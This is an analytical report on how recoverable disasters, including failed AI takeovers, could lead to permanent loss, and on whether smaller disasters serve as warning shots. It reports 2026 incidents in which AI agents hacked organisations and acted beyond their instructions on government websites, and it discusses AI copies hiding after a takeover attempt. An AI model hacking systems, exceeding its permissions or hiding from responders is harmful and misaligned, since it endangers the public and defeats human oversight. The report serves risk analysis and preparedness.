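A quiet period is weak evidence that the AI has gone. Suppose that responders think there is a 50 per cent chance that a dangerous copy survives, and that such a copy would have an 80 per cent chance of staying quiet for six months. After six quiet months, the chance that one survives is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44.

The silence has reduced the estimate by only six percentage points. The following signs would be more informative.

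| What responders can check | Recovery is more likely if | A pause is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Teams find fewer copies even as they search harder and in new places | Teams find fewer copies because they are searching less |
| Independent checks | Separate teams with separate equipment reach the same result | All the evidence comes from systems that the AI could have altered |
| Cause | Investigators know how control failed and have corrected it | The AI stopped, but nobody knows why |
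| Reconnection | Isolated regions regain power and networks without renewed attacks | Activity resumes wherever officials lift the measures |
| Dependence | Essential services can run by hand for weeks | Hospitals and food suppliers would fail in another shutdown |
| Authority | Officials give up emergency powers as the danger falls | Officials renew the powers without new evidence of danger |

Reconnecting systems is the most direct test of recovery, but it can also cause a relapse. Responders can limit that risk by reconnecting one region at a time, starting systems with only basic functions, and agreeing beforehand on what would make them disconnect again. Before reconnecting each new region, they should wait longer than the AI is known to have stayed hidden in the past. If it went unnoticed for three months before the attack, two weeks without problems is not long enough.

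## Tracing how a recoverable disaster could lead to a permanent loss

An engineered pandemic or a failed AI takeover can leave most people alive and still lead to permanent loss decades later. Survivors might rebuild under a government that nobody can remove, fight a worse war, or develop powerful AI with less care than before. If such outcomes are likely enough, even a funder who cares only about permanent losses has reason to fund work on recoverable disasters.

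### Beckstead's case for a dual focus

In 2015 Beckstead used this argument to explain why Open Philanthropy worked on disasters short of extinction. He defined a level 1 event as a continuous chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, and a level 2 event as one that ends in human extinction. He recommended a dual focus, working against both, even for someone who gives the far future overwhelming weight.

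Beckstead argued that level 1 events are much more likely than level 2 events for almost every danger he knew of, and that civilisation might not fully recover from one. He guessed that full recovery was significantly more likely than not. But historians disagree about what caused the progress of recent centuries, so nobody can be sure that it would resume. He compared humanity to someone who is looking after a sapling but knows little about trees, and so can't be confident that cutting off 40 per cent of its branches would make no difference to the full-grown tree.

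For example, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 4 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe and a 0.074 per cent chance of extinction through nuclear war, which leaves about 3.93 per cent for nuclear catastrophes with survivors. If 2 per cent of those catastrophes led to permanent loss, they would add 0.079 percentage points of existential risk, slightly more than direct extinction does. The last column of the table gives the chance of permanent loss at which catastrophes with survivors would add as much existential risk as direct extinction.

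| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe with survivors (per cent) | Extinction (per cent) | Break-even chance of permanent loss (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.2 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.79 | 0.01 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 3.93 | 0.074 | 1.9 |
| AI | Superforecasters | 1.75 | 0.38 | 22 |
| AI | Experts | 9 | 3 | 33 |

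Beckstead allowed that AI might be an exception. He thought deliberate misuse was arguably more likely than extinction by a misaligned AI, but called this his most debatable example and accepted that the two might be comparably likely. The table supports his caution. For pandemics and nuclear war, a small chance of failed recovery is enough to justify a dual focus. For AI, between a fifth and a third of the catastrophes with survivors would have to end in permanent loss to justify the same focus. The true break-even point is higher still, because a takeover can be permanent without killing everyone.

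The illustrative odds from earlier allow a rough estimate for AI. Suppose that 30 per cent of AI catastrophes are takeover attempts, and that a fifth of those leave survivors, who face a 47 per cent chance of permanent loss. After other AI disasters, the chance is 6 per cent. With the experts' forecasts, catastrophes that leave survivors contribute about 0.8 percentage points of existential risk, compared with 3 points from direct extinction. Only the forecasts come from a survey, and the other inputs are judgements or invented figures. Still, the result suggests that a funder focused on permanent loss should put extinction first for AI without ignoring catastrophes that leave survivors.

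Beckstead also describes how recovery might fail. Innovative science depends on experienced researchers passing on skills that they can't fully write down, and relatively few places are strong in it. A disaster that hit those places hardest could halt progress for decades. Meanwhile, people could still use existing weapons, so another catastrophe might kill the survivors, or an authoritarian regime might arise and use technology to make its power permanent. Beckstead calls these possibilities very speculative. Physics continued in Britain and the United States after Nazi Germany drove out many of its best physicists, but this is only a partial test because a worldwide disaster might leave no such refuge.

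### Having to build AI twice

MacAskill has proposed a more exact route. It begins with a catastrophic setback, which he defines as a disaster that sets civilisation's technology back at least a hundred years. If that happens after people have safely built superintelligent AI, their descendants will have to build it again and face the same dangers. MacAskill calls this extra danger "Sisyphus risk", after the man in Greek myth who must keep pushing the same boulder up a hill.

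Call the period from now until people have safely built superintelligence the first run. Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe during it, and q the chance of a later setback if humanity gets through. (In the formula p × (1 − Q) earlier, p had a different meaning, the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe.) For a catastrophe to happen in a second run, humanity must survive the first, suffer a setback and then fail. If the second run is as dangerous as the first, the chance of all three is

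(1 − p) × q × p.

MacAskill takes p from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. MacAskill supposes that q is 10 per cent. The second run adds 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total to 18.4 per cent.

Setbacks could also happen more than once. Let E be the chance that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe. Each run ends in catastrophe with probability p, or in a setback with probability (1 − p)q, after which humanity is back where it started and again faces the chance E. So

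E = p + (1 − p)qE,

which rearranges to

E = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)q).

With the same figures, E is 18.5 per cent, so allowing unlimited reruns instead of one adds only about 0.1 percentage points. Repetition matters only when setbacks are common. If q were 50 per cent, for example, E would be 29 per cent.

The model makes the largest difference for dangers that rarely kill everyone. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1 per cent. MacAskill supposes a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear war after the arrival of advanced AI causes a setback, and a 10 per cent existential risk in the rerun. That adds 0.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.10), bringing the total to about 0.6 per cent, six times Ord's figure.

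A setback makes people repeat the AI transition only if it comes after the first one. If a pandemic in 2030 delayed superintelligence from 2045 to 2150, people would still go through the dangerous transition only once. They would have to go through it twice if the pandemic came in 2060, after they had already made it. An earlier disaster can still raise p, for instance by leaving worse governments in charge of AI, but that is Beckstead's mechanism, not MacAskill's. A funder who applied the Sisyphus formula to an AI-assisted pandemic next year would be misapplying it.

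### Why reducing first-run risk usually does more

A one-point cut in p, from 17 to 16 per cent, lowers E by about 1.07 points. A one-point cut in q, from 10 to 9 per cent, lowers it by only 0.17 points. The reason is that p applies in every run, whereas q matters only if humanity survives the first run and then fails in a later one. In general, a small cut in q does more than an equal cut in p only if

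p(1 − p) > 1 − q.

With p at 17 per cent, q would have to exceed 86 per cent. Comparing proportional cuts also favours reducing p, since halving p lowers E by about 9.2 points and halving q lowers it by 0.8.

Cost could reverse these priorities. At these figures, cutting p by one point is worth about six times as much as cutting q by one point, so a funder should prefer to reduce setbacks if that costs less than about a sixth as much per point. Nobody has published good estimates of either cost.

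### How far to trust the Sisyphus figures

The algebra is correct, but the inputs are guesses. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". With q still at 10 per cent, one rerun adds about 0.5 percentage points of risk if p is 5 per cent and 2.5 percentage points if p is 50 per cent.

MacAskill drafted the model in about a day, with AI doing as much of the work as possible, and published it as work in progress. One reader noticed that the draft ended the first run only when people had solved alignment and the world had reasonably good governance, which would leave much less room for a later setback. MacAskill agreed that solving alignment should be enough to end the run.

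Another reader made a more serious objection, that surviving one run may show that the next is less risky. One heads from a fair coin doesn't help predict the next flip, but one heads from a coin with either two heads or two tails settles every later flip. AI risk may be partly like the second coin. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody could ever align a superintelligence, and that otherwise each run carries a 7.8 per cent risk. The first run still has a total risk of 17 per cent, but anyone who survives it has learned that alignment is possible, so the rerun adds about 0.65 percentage points of risk instead of 1.4. MacAskill accepted the point and thought it applied less to engineered pandemics, where survival depends more on luck.

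The second run could also be more dangerous than the first. MacAskill thinks that today's society is on course to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar, and that a society rebuilt after a collapse would probably do worse. If the first run had a 5 per cent risk and the rerun 20 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of a setback would add 1.9 percentage points to the total risk, over a third as much as the first run. Survivors might also lose knowledge about alignment, since few people have the practical skills and most of the records are digital. But they would have a strong incentive to recover this knowledge, and they might rediscover some of it while rebuilding capable AI.

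The most doubtful input may be q. Aligned superintelligence might prevent wars and pandemics, and machines that kept working through a pandemic could preserve the expertise of people who died. MacAskill replies that several rival powers may control advanced AI for decades before anyone has made the world secure. No one can observe this route yet, because it starts after superintelligence. If governments still have large nuclear arsenals at that point, or small groups can still engineer pandemics, q should be higher. The model also assumes that a run without a setback ends in lasting safety, which some philosophers question.

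### Moderate harms that add up

A permanent loss might also follow many moderate disasters, none of which looks existential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the second kind, AI-driven harms gradually weaken institutions until a shock they could once have absorbed causes an unrecoverable collapse.

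Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario unfolds roughly as follows.

1. Fake recordings and personalised propaganda make it hard for people to agree on facts, while surveillance discourages them from speaking freely. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.
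2. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents.
3. Financial markets crash and riots spread. People don't trust official instructions, and AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail under unfamiliar conditions.
4. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The blackout is the trigger, but the earlier damage determines whether people can respond. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly describe how a society may keep its engineers and equipment but lose the communication and clear authority it needs to organise them. Safeguards that look separate may also fail together if they depend on the same network.

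A small shock could be fatal to a society that hasn't fully recovered from earlier ones. Suppose a society's capacity to respond starts at 100, and the society collapses if that capacity falls below 40. Each shock removes 10 points, and repairs restore 8 before the next. The 27th shock then causes the collapse, although it is no larger than the first. If repairs restored all 10 points, the society would never collapse. The main question is therefore whether societies recover fully between shocks.

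Analysts could test how plausible Kasirzadeh's route is by comparing outages, frauds or disinformation campaigns of similar size over several years and measuring how long institutions took to recover. The route would be more plausible if recoveries were getting slower or stopping short of the previous level, and less plausible if institutions were learning from each shock. Counting AI incidents would not be enough, because the count would rise with the use of AI even if societies were coping better.

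Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, as the global spread of Covid-19 showed. This supports the claim that a crisis can spread but does little to show that a collapse would be permanent, since the world recovered from Covid-19 and the odds of rebuilding industry look good even after a severe collapse. The scenario ends with a possible irreversible collapse but doesn't explain what would keep survivors from rebuilding. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the hypothesis still lacks clear thresholds, formal models and ways to estimate its probability, and proposes computer simulations as a next step.

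Expert opinion gives the broader idea some support. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a United Nations briefing, used 254 survey responses to identify, from a list of 302 recognised hazards, 10 that could escalate worldwide. It separately named AI and climate change as processes that could create or amplify other hazards. Common features of escalating hazards included the erosion of trust and the ability to overwhelm emergency services. But the list largely left out AI hazards, so the survey is weak evidence about AI in particular.

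### Disasters as risk factors

Ord calls something a "risk factor" if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being a direct existential threat, and a "security factor" if it lowers that chance. A recoverable AI disaster could be a risk factor if it left governments poorer, more hostile to one another or less careful with technology.

The size of a risk factor is the difference that removing it would make. Let f be the chance that it occurs, and let R₁ and R₀ be the existential risk with and without it. Its contribution is

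f × (R₁ − R₀).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a war between great powers has a one-in-three chance of happening, and that existential risk is 21 per cent with the war and 15 per cent without it. Overall risk is then 17 per cent, and the possibility of war contributes 2 of those points. Ord estimated that great-power war effectively accounts for more than one percentage point of existential risk this century.

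*A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a competition to find weaknesses in influential arguments, calls the idea of risk factors useful but criticizes the chapter of Ord's book that presents it. Ord offers several ways to judge a risk's importance but no rule for combining them, so one person could put AI first because it has the highest probability, and another could put nuclear war first because it would weaken humanity against other dangers. The critics also doubt that experts can estimate unprecedented risks decades ahead. The formula partly resolves the first problem because it expresses risk factors and direct threats in the same unit. It can't resolve the second, since R₁ and R₀ are still guesses.

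The difference R₁ − R₀ also has to be causal. Poor relations between governments might make both war and reckless AI development more likely. In that case, preventing the war would remove less risk than a comparison of futures with and without the war suggests.

### Emergency powers, war and a hurried race

A disaster gives governments good reasons to act quickly, and powers meant for the emergency can outlast it. An AI-assisted pandemic might justify tracking everyone's movements, and a rogue AI might justify monitoring every large computer. The loss would become permanent if officials then used those systems to find and stop anyone who tried to remove them.

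Governments often keep such powers for a long time. Egypt declared a state of emergency in 1981 and did not lift it until 2012, and later governments declared new ones. Democracies also misuse surveillance. Kasirzadeh cites phone hacking aimed at opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups in Poland. But each of these cases involved a single country, and voters removed the Polish government in 2023. A permanent loss for humanity would require worldwide control with no realistic way out. One rough model of what might follow a great-power war gives a 1 per cent chance of a global totalitarian takeover and then a 1 per cent chance that nobody could ever escape it, or 1 in 10,000 overall. Both figures are guesses, and the second should be higher if AI could replace soldiers and police. Warning signs include courts losing the authority to review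 emergency powers and governments sharing the same surveillance system.

A recoverable disaster could also lead to a permanent loss through war. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* explains how a shift in power can lead to war even between governments that would both prefer a deal. A country that expects its rival to become much stronger may not trust the rival's promises about how it will behave later, and so may attack while it can still win. A lead in AI could create that fear, and so could an AI disaster that crippled one great power and spared another, especially if the victim suspected the disaster was an attack.

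The profile estimates the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. There have been about two such wars a century for the past 500 years, and a constant risk of 2 per cent a year would give an 80 per cent chance over 80 years. The profile's estimate is lower because nuclear deterrence, trade and democracy may have made war less likely. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by war over the next century between 0.05 and 2 per cent. A statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller is at the pessimistic end, and implies a 1.5 per cent chance of extinction from 50 wars. The profile's author thinks this is too high, because the model extrapolates to wars over a hundred times larger than the Second World War.

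None of these figures shows how much an AI disaster would raise the chance of war, which is the number a funder needs. Covid-19 did not start a war between great powers, but nobody seriously treated it as an act of war. Large cyberattacks of unknown origin would be more relevant evidence. This route would look more plausible if governments responded to them by moving forces or cutting off communication before they knew who was responsible.

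International tension can do damage even without a war. The number of nuclear warheads rose from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, although the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. The Soviet Union also continued to develop biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. After an AI disaster, governments might conclude that they needed more powerful AI for defence and could not wait for safety tests. Beckstead thinks a superintelligence would be significantly more likely to be misaligned if less capable scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world than if highly capable scientists built it in an open society.

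A hurried race is the most worrying of the three political routes because it needs the fewest further steps. The disaster only has to make the developers of the next generation of AI less careful, without destroying industry or producing a world government. Early signs would include shorter testing periods, governments exempting military AI from safety rules, and countries leaving agreements on AI. The main objection is that a disaster might frighten governments into slowing down instead, and the net effect is uncertain.

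### Counting the same disaster twice

A risk estimate can easily double-count a disaster that leads to permanent loss. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic has a 10 per cent chance of happening and, if it does, a 6 per cent chance of leading to permanent loss. An analyst might list 10 per cent under recoverable disasters and 0.6 per cent under existential ones. These add up to 10.6 per cent, although the chance of the pandemic is only 10 per cent. The correct entries are 9.4 per cent recoverable and 0.6 per cent existential.

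The two-part formula from Sienicki and Sienicki prevents this error because one part covers every possible future with a civilisation-scale catastrophe and the other covers the rest. They add that when a catastrophe and a permanent loss occur in the same future, analysts still have to show that the catastrophe contributed to the loss.

Risk factors can also be counted twice. Ord attributes a percentage point or more of existential risk to great-power war, but his 17 per cent total already includes it, because war does part of its damage by raising the risks from AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons. MacAskill's extra 1.4 points can mostly be added safely, since Ord's estimate covers the next hundred years and a rerun would probably come later. But if a forecaster's estimate of existential risk already includes everything that might follow a collapse, adding the risk from a rerun would count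 it twice.

If a pandemic would kill 50 million people and then lead to permanent tyranny, preventing it would avoid both the deaths and the lost future. The funder should therefore include both harms, but count the probability of each sequence of events only once.

The chance of recovery can also be a misleading measure of success. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, including a 1 per cent chance of one that ends in permanent loss, so the chance of recovering from a catastrophe is 90 per cent. A programme then halves the chance of a catastrophe to 5 per cent, mostly by preventing milder ones, and lowers the chance of permanent loss only to 0.9 per cent. The chance of recovery falls to 82 per cent, so the programme appears to have failed by that measure, even though it made both catastrophe and permanent loss less likely.

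## Asking whether smaller disasters would help prevent larger ones

A recoverable disaster could also make permanent loss less likely, if it frightened people into preparing for something worse. Suppose rogue AI agents shut down a country's hospitals for a month and thousands of patients die. Governments might respond by requiring the monitoring and outside testing that later stop an AI takeover. If better safeguards had prevented the hospital disaster, companies might have built far more powerful systems under the old rules. A safety programme that prevented every smaller disaster could therefore raise the risk of an unrecoverable one.

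People who work on AI risk call such a disaster a warning shot. Calling a limited disaster a warning shot assumes that it will lead people to prepare. The writer Gwern made a similar point after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023, calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" because what one person sees as a warning, another may see as a minor bug (comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*). A funder needs to know how often limited disasters lead to useful preparation, and how much difference the preparation makes.

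### The doomed climber

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) gives the sharpest argument that safety measures could backfire. It describes a rock climber who is four feet up and certain to fall eventually. She asks an onlooker for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. The onlooker should refuse, because a fall from where she is now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up might kill her. The AI version of the argument has four premises.

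1. A safety failure will happen. The paper defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. People should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if they adopt safety measures than if they don't.
4. If people expect an action to make things worse, they shouldn't take it.

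The conclusion is that people should not adopt AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible result. They ask which premise to give up and consider three kinds of reply.

Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety might improve faster than danger grows. The paper argues that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that it gets disproportionately harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas doing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes be ahead, and the later that happened, the more harm it would do.

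Mitigators reject the second premise. They would limit the damage that AI failures can do, so that a failure of more powerful AI need not be worse. Cappelen and colleagues think the same three problems apply to mitigation, and add that it may delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. But they accept ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, and allow that measures that make failures both rarer and less harmful could be a great idea. Their argument is therefore a poor reason to oppose stored food or hospital backups, unless these encourage companies to build powerful AI faster.

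Holists object to judging safety by the first failure alone. Some expect AI's benefits to outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues consider a dangerous gamble. Others argue that a serious first failure would teach more than a mild one, as a broken ankle teaches a climber more than a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that people may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. They admit they have no conclusive argument against the view that a serious failure would end AI development, while a mild one would not.

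The most damaging objection comes from one of the paper's own examples. A terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. If they do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total falls from 432,000 to 430,000. The police should obviously save the village. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI is less predictable, since a small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one, but this reply relies on the warning-shot argument. A climber who breaks a leg has to stop, whereas an AI company can repair its system after a failure and carry on. Preventing an early failure therefore saves lives overall unless that failure would have changed what people did next.

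### Reasons to expect little learning

Beckstead considered the objection that smaller disasters could serve as warning shots, which would weaken the case for his dual focus on preventing both extinction and lesser catastrophes. He replied that people's reactions to a disaster are too specific to prepare them well for other kinds. The 1918 influenza still features in arguments for protection against pandemics, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He also thought that a disaster which might itself derail civilisation was an extremely great harm to accept for better preparation against a larger disaster of the same type. He admitted that his overall judgement would be hard to justify formally.

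Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, was more pessimistic. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares 2022) treated Covid-19 as a practice run for AI. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. One obvious response was to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. Governments fund much of this work and few people profit from it, so a ban should have been far easier than restricting AI, which has enormous commercial backing. Yet governments were nowhere near a worldwide ban. Soares argued that anyone who expects them to do better with AI must explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

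Several readers thought he was generalising from one case. They pointed to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of computers before the year 2000, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. One defender replied that AI is a much harder problem than any of these. The computer repairs also count against the warning-shot argument, because governments and companies made them before anything had gone badly wrong.

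### Two reactors and a pandemic

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 was close to the best case for a warning shot. A valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped. American regulators then tightened the rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. By the end of the year, power companies had founded an institute to inspect plants and share lessons from incidents.

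However, the same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made a similar mistake but caught it in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues that it could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The industry could have learned the lesson from the smaller event, but acted on it only after the larger one.

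Three Mile Island did not prevent the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The Soviet reactor had a different design, with a flaw in its control rods that Soviet specialists had known about since at least 1983. This supports Beckstead, and shows that a lesson can fail to carry over even within one industry. Within five months of Chernobyl, however, governments had adopted a convention that obliges countries to report nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. Soviet engineers also modified the remaining reactors of that type.

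Covid-19 is the only one of the three disasters that killed more than 1 million people, and its results are the most mixed. A reader of Soares's post noted that Congress had dropped $30 billion of pandemic preparedness from a spending plan, although another thought that Congress had approved smaller sums. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, but left a central part for later negotiation. The same month, an American executive order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspended it elsewhere until officials had written new rules. Soares's example is therefore out of date, though the order fell far short of a worldwide ban. Three months later, the same government weakened a defence against pandemics when its health department cancelled nearly $500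 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind some of the most successful Covid-19 vaccines.

South Korea learned more from a much smaller outbreak. MERS, a related virus, killed 38 people there in 2015. The government then created a fast route for approving new tests, which it used in February 2020, weeks after its first Covid-19 case. The size of a disaster is evidently a poor guide to how much people learn from it.

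### What moved governments and AI companies in 2026

In 2026 a demonstrated AI capability was followed by a series of incidents, which allows a rough comparison between the two. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reports that in May a federal agency agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test some models before release.

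An executive order on testing advanced models followed in June. CIO Dive attributes the order to Mythos and calls it an about-face, since President Trump had scrapped a requirement for companies to submit safety tests on his first day back in office. But the order is voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that it rules out compulsory licensing and gives testers 30 days, while an earlier proposal had allowed up to 90. Mythos may also have had less influence than CIO Dive suggests. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said a related plan for security testing was under way before Mythos came out.

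The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June the government issued a compulsory export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two newer Anthropic models. Hugging Face didn't disclose the attack by OpenAI's agents until five weeks later, so that attack can't have prompted the directive.

The incidents had a more visible effect on companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI paused some of its training for that long after the attack. Even here, the attack was not the only cause. Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company first announced a pause after judging how good its Astra model might be at hacking. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways. Ortutay (2026) reports in *A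 timeline of developments in AI safety* that the company paused training of its most advanced models the next day, and soon afterwards delayed a release because its researchers had safety concerns.

OpenAI's executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began, according to a New York Times account cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If this is true, incidents changed the company's behaviour after argument had failed, as the warning-shot view predicts. That change would also fit Soares's view that companies are a better hope than governments.

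Governments mostly responded with investigations and voluntary commitments. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records, and Alabama and California later issued subpoenas. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, warns that much of the wider activity may be "churn" but thinks some of it could have real force. In September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that promises outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu describes the accord as industry self-regulation. The Speaker of the House offered "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

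Reporting rules advanced furthest. In October, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, after Anthropic revealed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that three federal agencies then published voluntary practices that cover near misses as well as incidents. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported on 30 November that companies still decide how, when and what to report. After Chernobyl, governments took roughly as long to agree on a binding duty to report.

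These incidents did little damage, so they are weak evidence about what governments would do after a million deaths. Forecasters surveyed before the summer put the chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 at 50 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some also expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

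### When a disaster teaches

The precedents suggest four conditions for a smaller disaster to help prevent a larger one. First, people must know what happened and agree on the cause. Investigators could trace the accident at Three Mile Island to a valve and a misread panel, but scientists and governments still dispute how Covid-19 began. AI incidents can go unnoticed. Ortutay reports that Anthropic found three break-ins by its models only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and that Google confirmed in September, after a newspaper asked, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

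Second, the survivors need the power to act. American regulators could order changes at every plant in the country, but no institution can do the same for every AI developer in the world. A disaster that crippled governments would leave fewer people able to apply its lessons.

Third, they need time. South Korea had almost five years between outbreaks, and the pandemic agreement took longer. A treaty that takes five years will come too late if the next dangerous AI system arrives within a year.

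Fourth, the lesson has to apply to the next danger. The table applies all four conditions to three possible disasters, with an AI takeover as the larger danger to come.

| Condition | Pandemic from an AI-designed virus | Long blackout caused by criminals using AI | Failed AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cause | Doubtful, because AI's part may be hard to prove | Likely in time, if logs survive | Likely, once the AI acts openly |
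| Power to act | Yes, but the outbreak absorbs attention | Yes, once power returns | Only if people regain control of key systems |
| Time | Possibly years | Possibly months, since others can copy the attack | Possibly none, if copies of the AI survive |
| A lesson that fits | Weak: screen DNA orders and limit access to models | Partial: keep backups and isolate systems | Strong: AI systems may pursue control |

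People would learn the most about preventing a successful AI takeover from a failed one, but a failed takeover is also the disaster least likely to leave them able to use what they learned. They would be more likely to recover from a pandemic or a blackout and act on it, but they might respond by controlling criminals more tightly instead of AI systems.

### Why this is no case for allowing disasters

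Whether disasters teach is a factual question. Even if they often do, it doesn't follow that anyone should let one happen. Simple arithmetic can make the idea look tempting. Counting only people alive now, a disaster that killed 1 million would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

1 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0125 percentage points.

A smaller disaster could help more often than it hurts and still make permanent loss more likely. Suppose the chance of a later permanent loss is 10 per cent. A disaster has a 30 per cent chance of prompting good rules that cut this to 8 per cent, a 20 per cent chance of starting a hurried race that raises it to 14 per cent, and otherwise changes nothing. On average, the disaster raises the chance of permanent loss by 0.2 percentage points (0.3 × (−2) + 0.2 × 4). These figures are invented, but a planner who assumed the opposite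 result would have no better evidence, because nobody can measure an effect this small or even tell whether it helps or harms.

The arithmetic also compares a disaster only with doing nothing, although people can learn in less harmful ways. Mythos prompted federal action without a disaster, and the nuclear industry could have learned what it needed to know from Davis-Besse if the warning had reached other plants. Anyone who let a disaster begin also couldn't be sure of stopping it at 1 million deaths. If the public found out, it would probably be angry at the people who had stood by, and distrust their advice about AI. And the victims would not have agreed to die for the lesson, which is decisive on many moral views, whatever the numbers.

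It is possible to prepare to learn from a disaster without permitting one. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost nobody is planning how to respond to a limited but alarming display of misalignment, even though such displays now look more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed. Funders could pay for investigators who are ready to start at once and for draft laws that a parliament could pass while attention lasts. They could also support the reporting of near misses, though Hoefer points out that a candid report may help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other engineers, so companies will need some protection to write one. The reporting would be working if developers changed their safeguards after a near miss at a rival company. If each company changed its safeguards only after its own agents had broken into something, the industry would be repeating the mistake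 made after Davis-Besse.

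## Weighing recoverable harm under different moral views

A disaster would be a terrible loss in itself, even if people learned from it how to prevent a larger one. How much that loss should count compared with a permanent one is a moral question that better forecasts can't resolve.

### Parfit's two gaps

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the first or the second step down is larger. He expected most people to choose the step from peace to the first war, but he thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was "very much greater".

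His reason was that civilisation could have a very long future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were compressed into a day, everything so far would take a fraction of a second. Survivors of the first war could continue that history, but the second war would end it.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the lost happiness of all the people who would never live. Others see little value in a sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They can reach Parfit's conclusion without counting future people, because the highest achievements in all three may lie far ahead.

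The comparison assumes that the survivors of the first war rebuild. If they had a 10 per cent chance of never rebuilding, a tenth of the lost future would count towards the first step instead of the second.

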